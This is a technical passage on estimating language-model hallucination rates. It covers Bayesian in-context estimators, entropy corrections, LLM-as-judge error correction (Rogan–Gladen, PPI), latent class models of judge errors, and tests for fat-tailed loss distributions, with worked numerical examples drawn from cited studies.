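The first factor is the chance that the model's answer would be a hallucination if f were the true rule. The second is the probability of f given the examples.

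A language model doesn't provide a probability for each rule, so the method uses the model's predictions instead. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one rule. It also makes the much stronger assumption that the model predicts the next answer as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would after seeing the examples. Under these assumptions, Doob's theorem implies that an endless run of further examples would determine the rule. A long list of further examples generated by the model therefore acts like a random draw from the rules that fit the real ones.

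The algorithm has four steps:

1. Have the model continue the prompt with several more questions and answers of its own.
2. Using this longer prompt, draw K answers to the question of interest and record their log probabilities. The ε quantile of these values is the cut-off.
3. Draw K answers using the original prompt and compute how probable each would be under the longer one. Count the share that falls below the cut-off.
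4. Repeat the whole procedure M times with different made-up examples and average the shares.

The choice of ε strongly affects which answers fall below the cut-off. Suppose the longer prompt gives "Sports" a probability of 90%, "Olympics" 7% and "Other" 3%. With ε = 0.05, only "Other" falls below the cut-off. With ε = 0.75, both "Olympics" and "Other" do. For tasks with a few fixed labels, the method therefore becomes a test of agreement when ε is high, because it counts how often the model's answer differs from the one the model would favour after seeing more examples.

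Jesson and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, for which they knew the true rule. They trained a small model to predict the values of random functions and set ε to 0.05. The estimates were close to the true hallucination rate when the prompt contained few examples, but too low when it contained many. Jesson and colleagues think one cause is that the trained model only approximates the ideal predictions.

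They then used Llama-2-7B on six text-classification tasks. For each prompt, they tested the estimate directly against p by comparing it with the share of 50 sampled answers that differed from the known label. With ε = 0.75, the estimate tracked this error rate closely when the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the subjectivity of sentences, or the topic of news stories. It failed on matching medical questions and on two tests of logical inference, where Llama-2-7B did little better than random guessing. On those three tasks, the assumption that the model predicts like an ideal reasoner was clearly wrong.

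Of the methods here, this one comes closest to estimating p without labels, but we would already need to know that the model can do the task. A model that confidently misreads the examples will probably generate new ones that fit the misreading, and the estimated rate will be low. The method also needs token probabilities and a prompt with solved examples, so it can't be used on a plain question such as when Kalai's birthday is.

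### Estimating entropy from a few answers

Ten samples are too few to measure entropy well, because rare meanings may not appear. If a model's answers are equally likely to have any of 20 meanings, the true entropy is ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, but the estimate from ten answers can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A standard correction, called Miller–Madow, adds (number of clusters − 1)/(2n), where n is the number of samples. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers, this raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1.00.

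Ma and Yang (2025) propose a more flexible correction in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*. "Unlabeled" here means that the method uses the sizes of the clusters and ignores their content, not that the answers lack true or false labels. The problem resembles estimating how many butterfly species live in a region from a catch that missed the rare ones, and Ma and Yang illustrate their method with such a catch from the 1940s.

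Their model treats the probability r of each meaning as a draw from an unknown distribution π. In n samples, the number of answers N with a given meaning then follows

P(N = j) = ∫ e^(−nr) · (nr)^j / j! dπ(r)

A program finds the π that makes the observed cluster sizes most likely. For ten answers, Ma and Yang allowed for 25 possible meanings, so the data in the example would be 6, 3, 1 and 22 zeros. The entropy estimate is

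H = 25 · ∫ −r · ln r dπ(r)

They tested it with four open-weight models on three question sets, using 200 questions per combination and ten answers per question. The AUROC was higher than with plain counting in 9 of the 12 combinations. The largest gain was 0.014 and the average gain was about 0.004, so the correction makes little difference with ten answers.

The test also used an unusual definition of a hallucination. For each question, Ma and Yang generated a reference answer at a temperature of 0.1 and 50 test answers at a temperature of 1. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a question as causing hallucinations if its test answers were, on average, too far from the reference. They did not check whether any of the answers, including the reference, were true.

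The experiment therefore shows that the spread of ten answers predicts the spread of another 50. Under these labels, a model would count as reliable if it gave the same false answer every time, as Ma and Yang acknowledge. It could also count as hallucinating if it gave many different correct answers to an open question.

Cluster sizes can still help estimate p once someone has checked the clusters. The Good–Turing estimate, an older solution to the same problem of unseen species, estimates the chance that the next answer has a new meaning as the number of single-member clusters divided by n. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1, that is 1/10. If all three clusters are false, p̂ is 100%, but the correct answer could be among the meanings that haven't appeared yet, and p could easily be 90%.

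## Using a model as judge and correcting for its mistakes

Checking one answer per cluster saves little work when the answers are long, because nearly every answer forms its own cluster and can contain dozens of claims. Researchers usually leave these checks to a judge, a language model that labels another model's answers. Judges make mistakes, but researchers who know how often a judge errs can correct the hallucination rate estimated from its labels.

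### From an answer to a label

Most pipelines for long answers have four steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** A model rewrites the answer as short statements that make sense on their own. "She was born in Lyon in 1931" becomes one claim about the place and one about the year.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** A search program finds passages that bear on each claim.
3. **Label each claim.** The judge reads the claim next to the evidence and chooses a label.
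4. **Combine the labels.** A fixed rule turns the claim labels into one label for the answer.

Splitting answers into claims seems to add few errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and three claims were missing.

The choice of labels matters more. The judge in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) chooses among "supported", "irrelevant", "unverifiable" and "non-factual", and only the first counts as support. This scheme suits questions about a given set of documents. For claims about the world, it would count every failed search as a hallucination, even when the claim is true but obscure.

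*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) combines labels by the strictest rule, under which a claim is supported only if all of its parts are. Applied to whole answers, this rule fits the convention that one falsehood makes a biography a hallucination, but it also produces more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of true claims, independently, it will flag 18% of answers with 20 claims, all true. The rule also makes bad answers easier to catch, since a judge that catches 60% of false claims will flag 94% of answers that contain three of them. Correcting p therefore requires the judge's error rates for whole answers, because its error rates for claims are a poor guide to them.

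### How accurate current judges are

*Distill and Align* reports an average balanced accuracy of 71% across six test settings with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would give 50%.

Stronger models can agree with people more often. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol and three graduate annotators graded answers from four frontier models on a three-way scale, and their labels matched on 90% to 93% of the answers. On average, the judge rated 40.7% of answers complete and the annotators rated 39.2% complete. This 1.5-point gap is much smaller than the 8% of answers with different labels, probably because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Such cancellation is likely when the rate is near 40%. If only 1% of answers are false, missed hallucinations will be too few to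 offset the false alarms.

Some disagreements between the judge and a human depend on what counts as an error. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a 9.6% rate of answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted and a human rejected. Many of these were vague dates, such as "early 17th century" for 1608, or statements that the evidence was insufficient. Neither is a hallucination, so the judge's label would be better for measuring p.

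Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 88% of 49 claims, and the judges agreed with one of these annotators on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 flagged as unsupported 12 claims that this annotator considered supported. If about half of the 102 claims were supported, its false-positive rate was over 20%. Another judge had accepted half of the sampled claims and rejected the other half, so the sample probably had more borderline cases than ordinary answers do.

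Correcting a hallucination rate measured by a judge requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of hallucinations it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of correct answers it flags). Agreement alone is not enough, because if 1% of answers are false, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth 99% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a much lower figure for an automatic check on an agent in commercial use, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, and the check caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In another batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it caught about 18% of the recurring problems across all batches.

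Using 0.2 as the sensitivity of a hallucination judge would be a mistake, because the problems included lost orders and ignored cancellations as well as invented facts, and the unit was a recurring problem instead of an answer. The judge model also flagged far more than this figure suggests. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the program that decided whether a conversation passed ignored the judge's notes and scores and used only crashes, missing responses and violations of a few fixed rules. The study does show that sensitivity has to be measured on the final label, after every step of the pipeline.

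Human reviewers also miss errors. When two annotators read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 conversations flagged by both. A judge's sensitivity is therefore measured only against the errors that people found.

### What a detector can learn from true statements

The judges described so far are general-purpose models. One could also train a detector, and Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied what it could learn in principle. Their setting is abstract:

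- There is a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite. Each world makes some statements true and all others false. One of the worlds is real, but the detector doesn't know which.
- The detector receives the true statements of the real world one at a time. They can come in any order, with repeats, but each one appears eventually.
- It can also find out whether the language model would ever produce a given statement.
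- After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point onwards.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a list of worlds if and only if a learner could identify the real world from its true statements. Mathematicians have studied this identification problem since the 1960s and know it can be solved only under a restrictive condition.

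The obstacle is that true statements cannot rule out a world in which all the real truths hold and some statements that are actually false are true as well, because a true statement rules out only the worlds in which it is false.

A small example shows how this defeats a detector. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The language model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all are true. We reveal true statements to the detector in order. At some point it has to guess "no hallucinations", or it would fail in the world where everything is true. Suppose it does so after statement 50. World 50 has no more true statements to reveal, so we repeat statement 50 until the detector changes its guess, as it must to succeed in that world. Then we reveal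 statement 51 and continue in the same way. The detector keeps changing its guess forever, although every statement is eventually revealed to be true.

(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the true statements of each world are the multiples of one number, and they write that no detector exists for it. In fact one does, because the smallest number revealed eventually identifies the world. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.)

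Labelled falsehoods remove the obstacle. Suppose that every statement eventually appears with a correct label, "true" or "false". The detector checks whether the model would produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and guesses "hallucinates" as soon as it finds one. If the model produces a false statement, that statement will eventually be labelled and the detector will find it. If the model produces none, the detector never guesses "hallucinates". This works for every countable list of worlds.

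Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with expert feedback. The proof gives only limited support for that, because its detector never generalizes. It can flag a false statement only after that exact statement has appeared with its label. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, assumes that the labels contain no errors, and does not include prompts.

The negative result is similarly distant from practice, because it concerns certainty about whether a model ever says anything false. Estimating p is easier, because a judge can be wrong 3% of the time as long as we know that error rate. Karbasi and colleagues mention a version where the task is to decide whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold. This would be closer to measuring p, but they leave it to future work.

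Still, a simpler form of the lesson applies to any judge. A calibration set is a set of answers with known labels, used to measure a judge's errors. If it contains only correct answers, one can measure how often the judge wrongly flags an answer, but not how many hallucinations it misses.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, f its false-positive rate and q the share of answers that it flags. Each flagged answer is either a hallucination that the judge caught or a correct answer that it flagged by mistake, so on average

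q = s · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (s − f) · p

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This requires s to be larger than f. If the two are equal, the judge flags true and false answers at the same rate, and its labels contain no information about which answers are false.

Suppose that p = 1%, s = 80% and f = 3%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are hallucinated and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags 297 of the 9,900 correct answers. It therefore flags 3.77% of all answers, and 79% of its flags are wrong. The formula recovers the true rate: (3.77% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 1%.

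However, the result is very sensitive to f:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected hallucination rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 2.3% |
| 3% (true value) | 1.0% |
| 4% | −0.3%, reported as 0% |

An error of 20 percentage points in the sensitivity, s, distorts the estimate less than an error of one point in f. With f = 3%, assuming a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80% gives an estimate of 1.4%, and assuming 100% gives 0.8%.

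Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain why. They work at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content to estimate how often users see material that breaks the rules. The relative error of the uncorrected rate is

(q − p) / p = f/p − (1 − s + f)

As p falls, f/p grows without limit, while the second term stays the same and never exceeds 1. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, both the true rate and the false-positive rate are 0.1%, so about half of all flags are false. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives. They report the uncorrected rate when f is small and suggest correcting it once f reaches about a tenth of the reported rate. In the example with p = 1%, f is 80% of the reported rate.

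The correction fails if the judge flags nothing, because q = 0 and the formula gives zero or a negative number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. That is right for their system, whose sensitivity was close to zero in the batch where it flagged nothing. But if someone has measured the judge's sensitivity, a result of zero flags still gives an upper bound. If a judge with s = 80% flags none of 1,000 independent answers, the rule of three limits q to 0.3%, so p is at most about 0.3% / 0.8, or 0.4%.

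### How much calibration it takes

The calibration set is itself a sample, so s and f are only estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty. With n judged answers and a calibration set of m₁ hallucinated and m₀ correct ones, it is

variance of p̂ ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

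When p is small, the term with p² is close to zero and the term with f dominates. In the example, with 10,000 judged answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the rate being measured. With 10,000 correct calibration answers instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.33 points. Lee and colleagues recommend running a pilot with about ten answers of each kind, then choosing the mix that reduces the uncertainty most. When hallucinations are rare, nearly all the calibration answers should be correct ones.

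If people have to label the answers used for calibration, it may be better to skip the judge. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate the judge with using them to label the answers of interest directly. If the judge is equally accurate on true and false answers and p = 1%, their result implies that calibration is better only when that accuracy exceeds 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough for calibration to be better at any value of p, although one judge was on an easier benchmark.

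### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the reported rate without estimating s and f separately. One takes a random subset of the judged answers, labels it by hand and subtracts the judge's average error on that subset:

p̂ = q − average of (judge's label − true label)

A label is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Suppose people label 1,000 answers and find 10 hallucinations, while the judge flags 38. The judge's average error is (38 − 10) / 1,000 = 2.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 3.77% − 2.8% = 0.97%.

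Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled answers are a random subset. They also analyse PPI++, a version that gives the judge's labels a weight λ between the two samples:

p̂ = (true rate in the labelled subset) + λ · (judge's rate in the other answers − judge's rate in the subset)

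With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For p = 1%, s = 80% and f = 3%, with 10,000 judged answers and another 1,000 that have both kinds of label, their formulas give:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 |
| PPI | 0.59 |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 0.31 |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.19) | 0.29 |

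Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both give worse estimates here than the human labels alone. Ordinary PPI beats the human labels only if the judge's false alarms are rarer than its correct flags, and in this example they are nearly four times as common. PPI++ does improve on the human labels, but only by about as much as 170 extra labels would, because a judge with a 3% false-positive rate adds little information when only 1% of answers are false.

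A person who reads only a few answers learns more from flagged ones. In a random sample of 50 of the 377 flagged answers, about 21% would be real hallucinations. Multiplying this share by the reported 3.77% gives 0.8%, with a standard error of about 0.22 points. This estimates s · p, the rate of hallucinations that the judge caught, which is a lower limit for p. Dividing by a sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 1% for p. Fifty answers are enough for this precision because the calculation no longer uses the false-positive rate f, but the sample doesn't include hallucinations that the judge missed.

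The two corrections also fail in different ways. PPI is reliable only if the labelled answers have the same proportion of hallucinations as the rest. If half the labelled answers were hallucinated, the judge would flag only 41.5% of them, so PPI would add the missing 8.5 points and estimate 12.3% instead of 1%. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased here, provided that s and f are the same for the labelled and unlabelled answers.

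That last condition often fails. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which s − f was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Its uncorrected labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction divides by s − f, so when s − f is small it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++ with separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

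### Many samples of one prompt

If s and f can differ between two models that answer the same questions, they can also differ between prompts. This causes a particular problem with repeated samples, because most of them contain the same few claims. A judge that mislabels one of those claims will probably do so every time it appears, however many samples one draws.

Of GPT-4o's 500 answers about the height of Mount Bartle Frere, 6 gave the outdated figure. If the judge's search found one of the government websites with that figure, the judge would flag the 494 correct answers and accept the 6 false ones. It would report a hallucination rate of 98.8%, when the true rate is 1.2%. Applying the correction with s = 80% and f = 3% would raise the estimate to 124%.

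The correction also introduces error when the judge is right. If the judge labels all 500 answers correctly, the uncorrected rate is 1.2%, and the same formula changes it to −2.3%. The formula uses the average false-positive rate of 3%, but on this prompt f is either about 0% or about 100%, depending on what the search finds.

Across many prompts, such errors create a false split between "always" and "never". If a model never hallucinates on any of 1,000 prompts, but the judge wrongly flags every answer to 30 of them, the reported rates are 100% for those 30 prompts and 0% for the other 970. A perfect judge would give the same rates for a model with self-consistent errors on 3% of prompts. Sending the flagged prompts again wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because every new answer would be flagged in both. The correction can still recover the average over all prompts, since the overall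 false-positive rate is 3%, but it can't recover how p is distributed.

The judge can also miss real self-consistent errors. Suppose that 3% of prompts always produce a hallucination, the rest never do, and the judge is either right on every sample of a prompt or wrong on every sample. If s = 80% and f = 3%, the judge reports a hallucination rate of 100% on 5.3% of prompts. Only 45% of those prompts really produce hallucinations, and the judge misses a fifth of the prompts that do.

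The amount of evidence depends more on how many different claims the answers contain than on how many answers there are. If 10,000 samples repeat the same five claims, the judge's labels are closer to five pieces of evidence than to 10,000. It makes sense to count how often each claim appears and check the most common ones by hand, whether or not the judge flagged them. For claims that appear in only a few samples, it is more reasonable to correct the labels using the judge's average error rates, because mistakes across many different claims can average out.

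### Estimating a judge's errors without labels

Repeated judgements can, under some conditions, reveal a judge's error rates without any true labels. Suppose that a judge with s = 80% and f = 3% labels every answer ten times and that its mistakes are independent. Most hallucinated answers would get seven to nine flags, while most correct ones would get none. A plot of the number of flags would have two separate humps. Their positions reveal s and f, and their sizes reveal the share of hallucinated answers. Statisticians call this a latent class model, because the true class of each answer is hidden. With N judgements per answer, the number of flags k follows

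k ~ (1 − p) · Binomial(N, f) + p · Binomial(N, s)

This model fails if the judge repeats its mistakes. A hallucination that the judge always misses gets no flags and looks just like a correct answer. The humps then sit at zero and ten flags, and the judge's estimated error rate comes out close to zero.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how common such repetition is. They had seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. They tested each judge with three prompts, one of which withheld the reference, on 150 answers from a balanced set and 100 from a harder one, giving 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set. Each judge labelled each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

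Among answers with the same true label, the correlation ρ between two judgements of one answer was 0.50 to 0.93 on the balanced set. The number of independent judgements that N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, which is less than two for these judges. This experiment repeated the judgement of one fixed text. Different samples of the same prompt vary in wording, which may weaken the correlation, but claims with the same content seem likely to keep much of it.

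Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model, which allows for the correlation. Each answer has its own probability of getting a flag, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1) with mean s for hallucinated answers and f for correct ones. With c = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the number of flags follows

k ~ (1 − p) · BetaBinomial(N, f·c, (1 − f)·c) + p · BetaBinomial(N, s·c, (1 − s)·c)

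The model assumes that s is larger than f and that ρ is the same for true and false answers. Five or more judgements per answer are enough to determine all four unknowns in almost every case, as long as ρ is below 1. If ρ equals 1, all judgements of an answer are identical, so no number of them is enough.

Zhang and Martinez then compared the estimates with human labels. In all 42 settings, the true share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell outside the binomial model's 95% interval. The model also underestimated the judge's total error rate every time, typically by 31 percentage points. On the balanced set, the beta-binomial intervals contained the true value in 90% of settings, partly because they were very wide, averaging 53 percentage points. On the harder set, they contained it in only 57% of settings.

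Most of the failures on the harder set came from seven settings in which the judge did no better than chance or worse. All seven withheld the reference answer. Without labels, the model can't distinguish a judge that is usually right from one that is usually wrong, so it assumes the former and gets everything backwards. More generally, accuracy depended on the difference between s and f:

| s − f | Settings | Average error in the estimated share of wrong answers |
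| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |

Even the best group had an average error of 2.7 percentage points, so this method can't measure a hallucination rate of 1%. The test answers were also wrong much more often, 51% of the time in the balanced sample and 76% in the harder one. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the beta-binomial model still underestimated the judge's total error rate by 19 points when the true rate was 25%.

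A few true labels helped more than extra judgements. Adding true labels for 10% of the answers reduced the average error from 12.2 to 2.7 points in the settings where s was larger than f. Randomly chosen labels would help less, because Zhang and Martinez selected the labelled answers to have the right mix of true and false ones. They recommend PPI when a random labelled sample is available and only the overall rate matters.

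The latent class model also has a problem when many samples come from one prompt, because it treats the answers as separate cases, each with its own probability of being flagged. If 1,000 samples make the same false claim and the judge always accepts it, the mistake would not show up in the pattern of judgements.

### Calibrating on checkable prompts

Prompts whose answers a program can look up offer a compromise, because they make it affordable to build a calibration set large enough to estimate f precisely. The procedure has four steps:

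1. Draw answers to checkable prompts from the model under study, with the same settings as for the open prompt.
2. Label them by lookup, and read some of the flagged ones to catch errors in the lookup itself.
3. Run the judge on the same answers without giving it the lookup results, and calculate s and f.
4. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's reported rate on open prompts.

Withholding the lookup results from the judge matters because the judge won't have them on open prompts. According to Zhang and Martinez, the developers of the benchmark they used found that judges were 5 to 18 percentage points less accurate without the reference answer. PPI isn't suitable here because the checkable answers are not a random subset of the open ones and probably contain a different share of hallucinations.

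The procedure assumes that the judge has the same s and f on both kinds of prompt, but there is little reason to expect this to hold exactly. Checking whether a package exists differs from checking a claim about medieval history, and in Fiedler's experiment the error rates changed with the subject even with the same judge and models.

Measuring the judge's error rates separately on several kinds of checkable prompt at least shows how much they vary. Suppose the judge flags 3.77% of answers to open prompts, its sensitivity is 80%, and its false-positive rate is 1% on leases, 3% on package names and 5% on citations. The corrected rate is then 3.5%, 1% or zero, depending on which kind the open prompts resemble most. If that is unknown, the estimate should be a range from 0% to 3.5%, and even that could be too narrow if the judge does worse on open prompts than on any of the checkable ones.

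## Testing whether a tail is fat

A tail test is useful only for a quantity that can take very large values, such as the amount of false text, the size of a cascade or the amount of harm. Such values are rare, so even a big data set contains few of them, and several distributions may fit them about equally well.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out what has become the usual procedure. Applied to repeated samples of one prompt, with a first step added for ceilings, it goes like this:

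1. State any ceiling on the quantity, such as a token limit or the top of a severity scale.
2. Plot the survival curve, which shows the share of answers at or above each value x, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α. An exponential bends downwards more and more steeply.
3. Choose a threshold u, because power laws rarely hold for small values. Clauset and colleagues try each possible threshold and keep the one with the smallest gap between the observed and fitted curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical difference between them).
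4. Fit the exponent α to the values above u, known as exceedances.
5. Simulate about 2,500 data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and count how many fit worse than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer do.
6. Compare the power law with other families of distributions.
7. Report the uncertainty in both α and u. Resampling the answers many times and repeating steps 3 and 4 gives a range for each.

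The plot is useful for spotting problems, but the slope of a line drawn through it is a poor estimate of α. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, found such estimates biased and recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable. Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 values with a true α of 1.5. A straight line through the histogram gave 0.39, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50. (Their published exponents are one higher, because they describe the probability density instead of the survival curve.)

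### Estimating the exponent by hand

For n values above a threshold u, the maximum-likelihood estimate and its approximate standard error are

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u), SE ≈ α̂/√n

Suppose that five answers cause losses of 2, 3, 4, 8 and 20 thousand dollars, and the threshold is 1 thousand. The logarithms are 0.693, 1.099, 1.386, 2.079 and 2.996, which add up to 8.253. Therefore

α̂ = 5/8.253 ≈ 0.61, SE ≈ 0.61/√5 ≈ 0.27

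The exact 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 1.24. A loss twice as large is only 13% less likely at the lower end, but 58% less likely at the upper end. The interval also includes 1, and the mean is finite only above 1, so five values are too few to show whether the mean loss is finite.

With 100 exceedances and the same average logarithm, the standard error would fall to 0.06 and the interval would be about 0.49 to 0.73. That would be precise enough to conclude that the mean is infinite, provided the tail is a power law.

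The formula doesn't test that condition, because it returns an exponent for any data. The estimate depends on the data only through their geometric mean (*Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, 2012). Five losses of 5.21 thousand dollars each would also give α̂ = 0.61, although five identical losses are no evidence of a fat tail.

### Comparing other distributions

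At a minimum, the comparison should include these families:

| Family | Survival curve for large x | Tail | On logarithmic axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | e^(−λx) | Thin | Bends down sharply |
| Stretched exponential, β < 1 | e^(−λx^β) | Heavy, not fat | Bends down more gently |
| Log-normal | Normal tail in ln x | Heavy, not fat | Bends down slowly |
| Truncated power law | Roughly x^(−α) · e^(−λx) | Thin in the end | Nearly straight, then bends down |
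| Power law | x^(−α) | Fat | Straight |

The difference in log-likelihood between two families fitted above the same threshold shows which fits better. For the five losses, the best exponential fits slightly better than the best power law, with a log-likelihood of −14.3 against −15.8, even though the largest loss is ten times the smallest.

A difference of 1.5 could easily be chance. Vuong's test, which Clauset and colleagues use, compares the total difference with how much the difference varies from one value to the next. Here that variation has a standard deviation of 0.43, so the test statistic is

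−1.48 / (√5 × 0.43) ≈ −1.5

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, so the test does not show that either family fits better. The test assumes a large sample, so this example with five values only illustrates the arithmetic. A pure power law is a truncated one with λ = 0, so the truncated version always fits at least as well. Comparing these two therefore requires a modified test or a penalty for the extra parameter.

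One hundred exceedances are often too few to tell which family of distributions a tail belongs to. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and on average their goodness-of-fit test could not rule out a power law for any of them. They also found that choosing the threshold reliably can take about 1,000 values above it. With 100 exceedances, the standard error of α is about 10% of its value, but it may still be unclear whether the tail follows the power law that α is meant to describe.

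Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives an example from language models. Zhou used the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than y, given that a value exceeds it at all, is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is positive for a fat tail (where α = 1/ξ), zero for an exponential tail, and negative for a tail with a finite end. If an interval for ξ includes zero, the data don't establish a fat tail. An interval above zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because a moderately sized sample from a log-normal can also give such an interval.

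Zhou measured the toxicity of one answer to each of 2,000 prompts and fitted the top 5% (100 exceedances). Adding noise to a Qwen model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.009. The goodness-of-fit test had not rejected the fit to the smaller sample.

To detect a true difference Δ between two shapes 80% of the time, each group needs at least

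n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

exceedances. For Δ = 0.1 and ξ near zero, that is about 1,570, which is the figure Zhou planned for. For ξ = 0.9, close to the estimates above, it is about 5,700.

The choice of threshold can also produce false results. Zhou compared four models at five thresholds, and one pair seemed to have clearly different tails at only one threshold. Zhou rejected this result because the estimates moved too much between neighbouring thresholds. Showing the estimate over a range of thresholds makes such false results easy to see.

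### Ceilings, wrong labels and pooled prompts

A token limit cuts off the longest answers, so their full lengths are unknown. Ignoring this makes the tail look thinner than it is. Suppose the largest recordable loss in the earlier example were 10, so that the loss of 20 was recorded as 10. Treating it as an ordinary value would give α̂ = 0.66. The correct method treats it as "at least 10", keeping its logarithm in the sum but leaving it out of the count, which gives 4/7.560 = 0.53.

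A bounded score can also make a tail look fat. Zhou's toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, yet the first fits gave ξ of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean a power law with α near 1. The fits were poor for three of the four models. Zhou then converted each score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. For the top 1% of scores, the fits became acceptable and ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0.

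Zhou concludes that the true tails are light. That is right for log-odds, but an exponential tail in log-odds is a power-law tail in odds. The data alone can't determine which scale matters, so anyone claiming that a tail is fat has to state the scale.

**Wrong labels.** False alarms distort the far end of the tail most, because real cases are rarest there. Suppose that 10% of answers truly score at least 1 for severity, 1% at least 2 and 0.1% at least 3. A judge that mistakenly gives a score of 3.5 to another 0.5% of answers, all of them correct, would report 10.5%, 1.5% and 0.6%. The true shares fall by a factor of ten at each step, but the reported ones fall by factors of 7 and 2.5, which looks like a much heavier tail. Five out of six answers scored at least 3 would be correct, so it is worth checking every answer in the tail by hand, or at least every distinct claim.

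**Pooled prompts.** Mixing prompts with different thin tails can look like a power law. Suppose losses on every prompt are exponentially distributed, and 90% of the answers come from prompts with an average loss of 1, 9% from prompts with an average of 10, and 1% from prompts with an average of 100. In the pooled data, 42% of losses exceed 1, 4.2% exceed 10 and 0.37% exceed 100. Each tenfold increase in the threshold cuts the probability of exceeding it to about a tenth, as in a power law with α = 1, even though no single prompt has a fat tail. The probability starts to fall clearly faster than that power law only beyond a few hundred.

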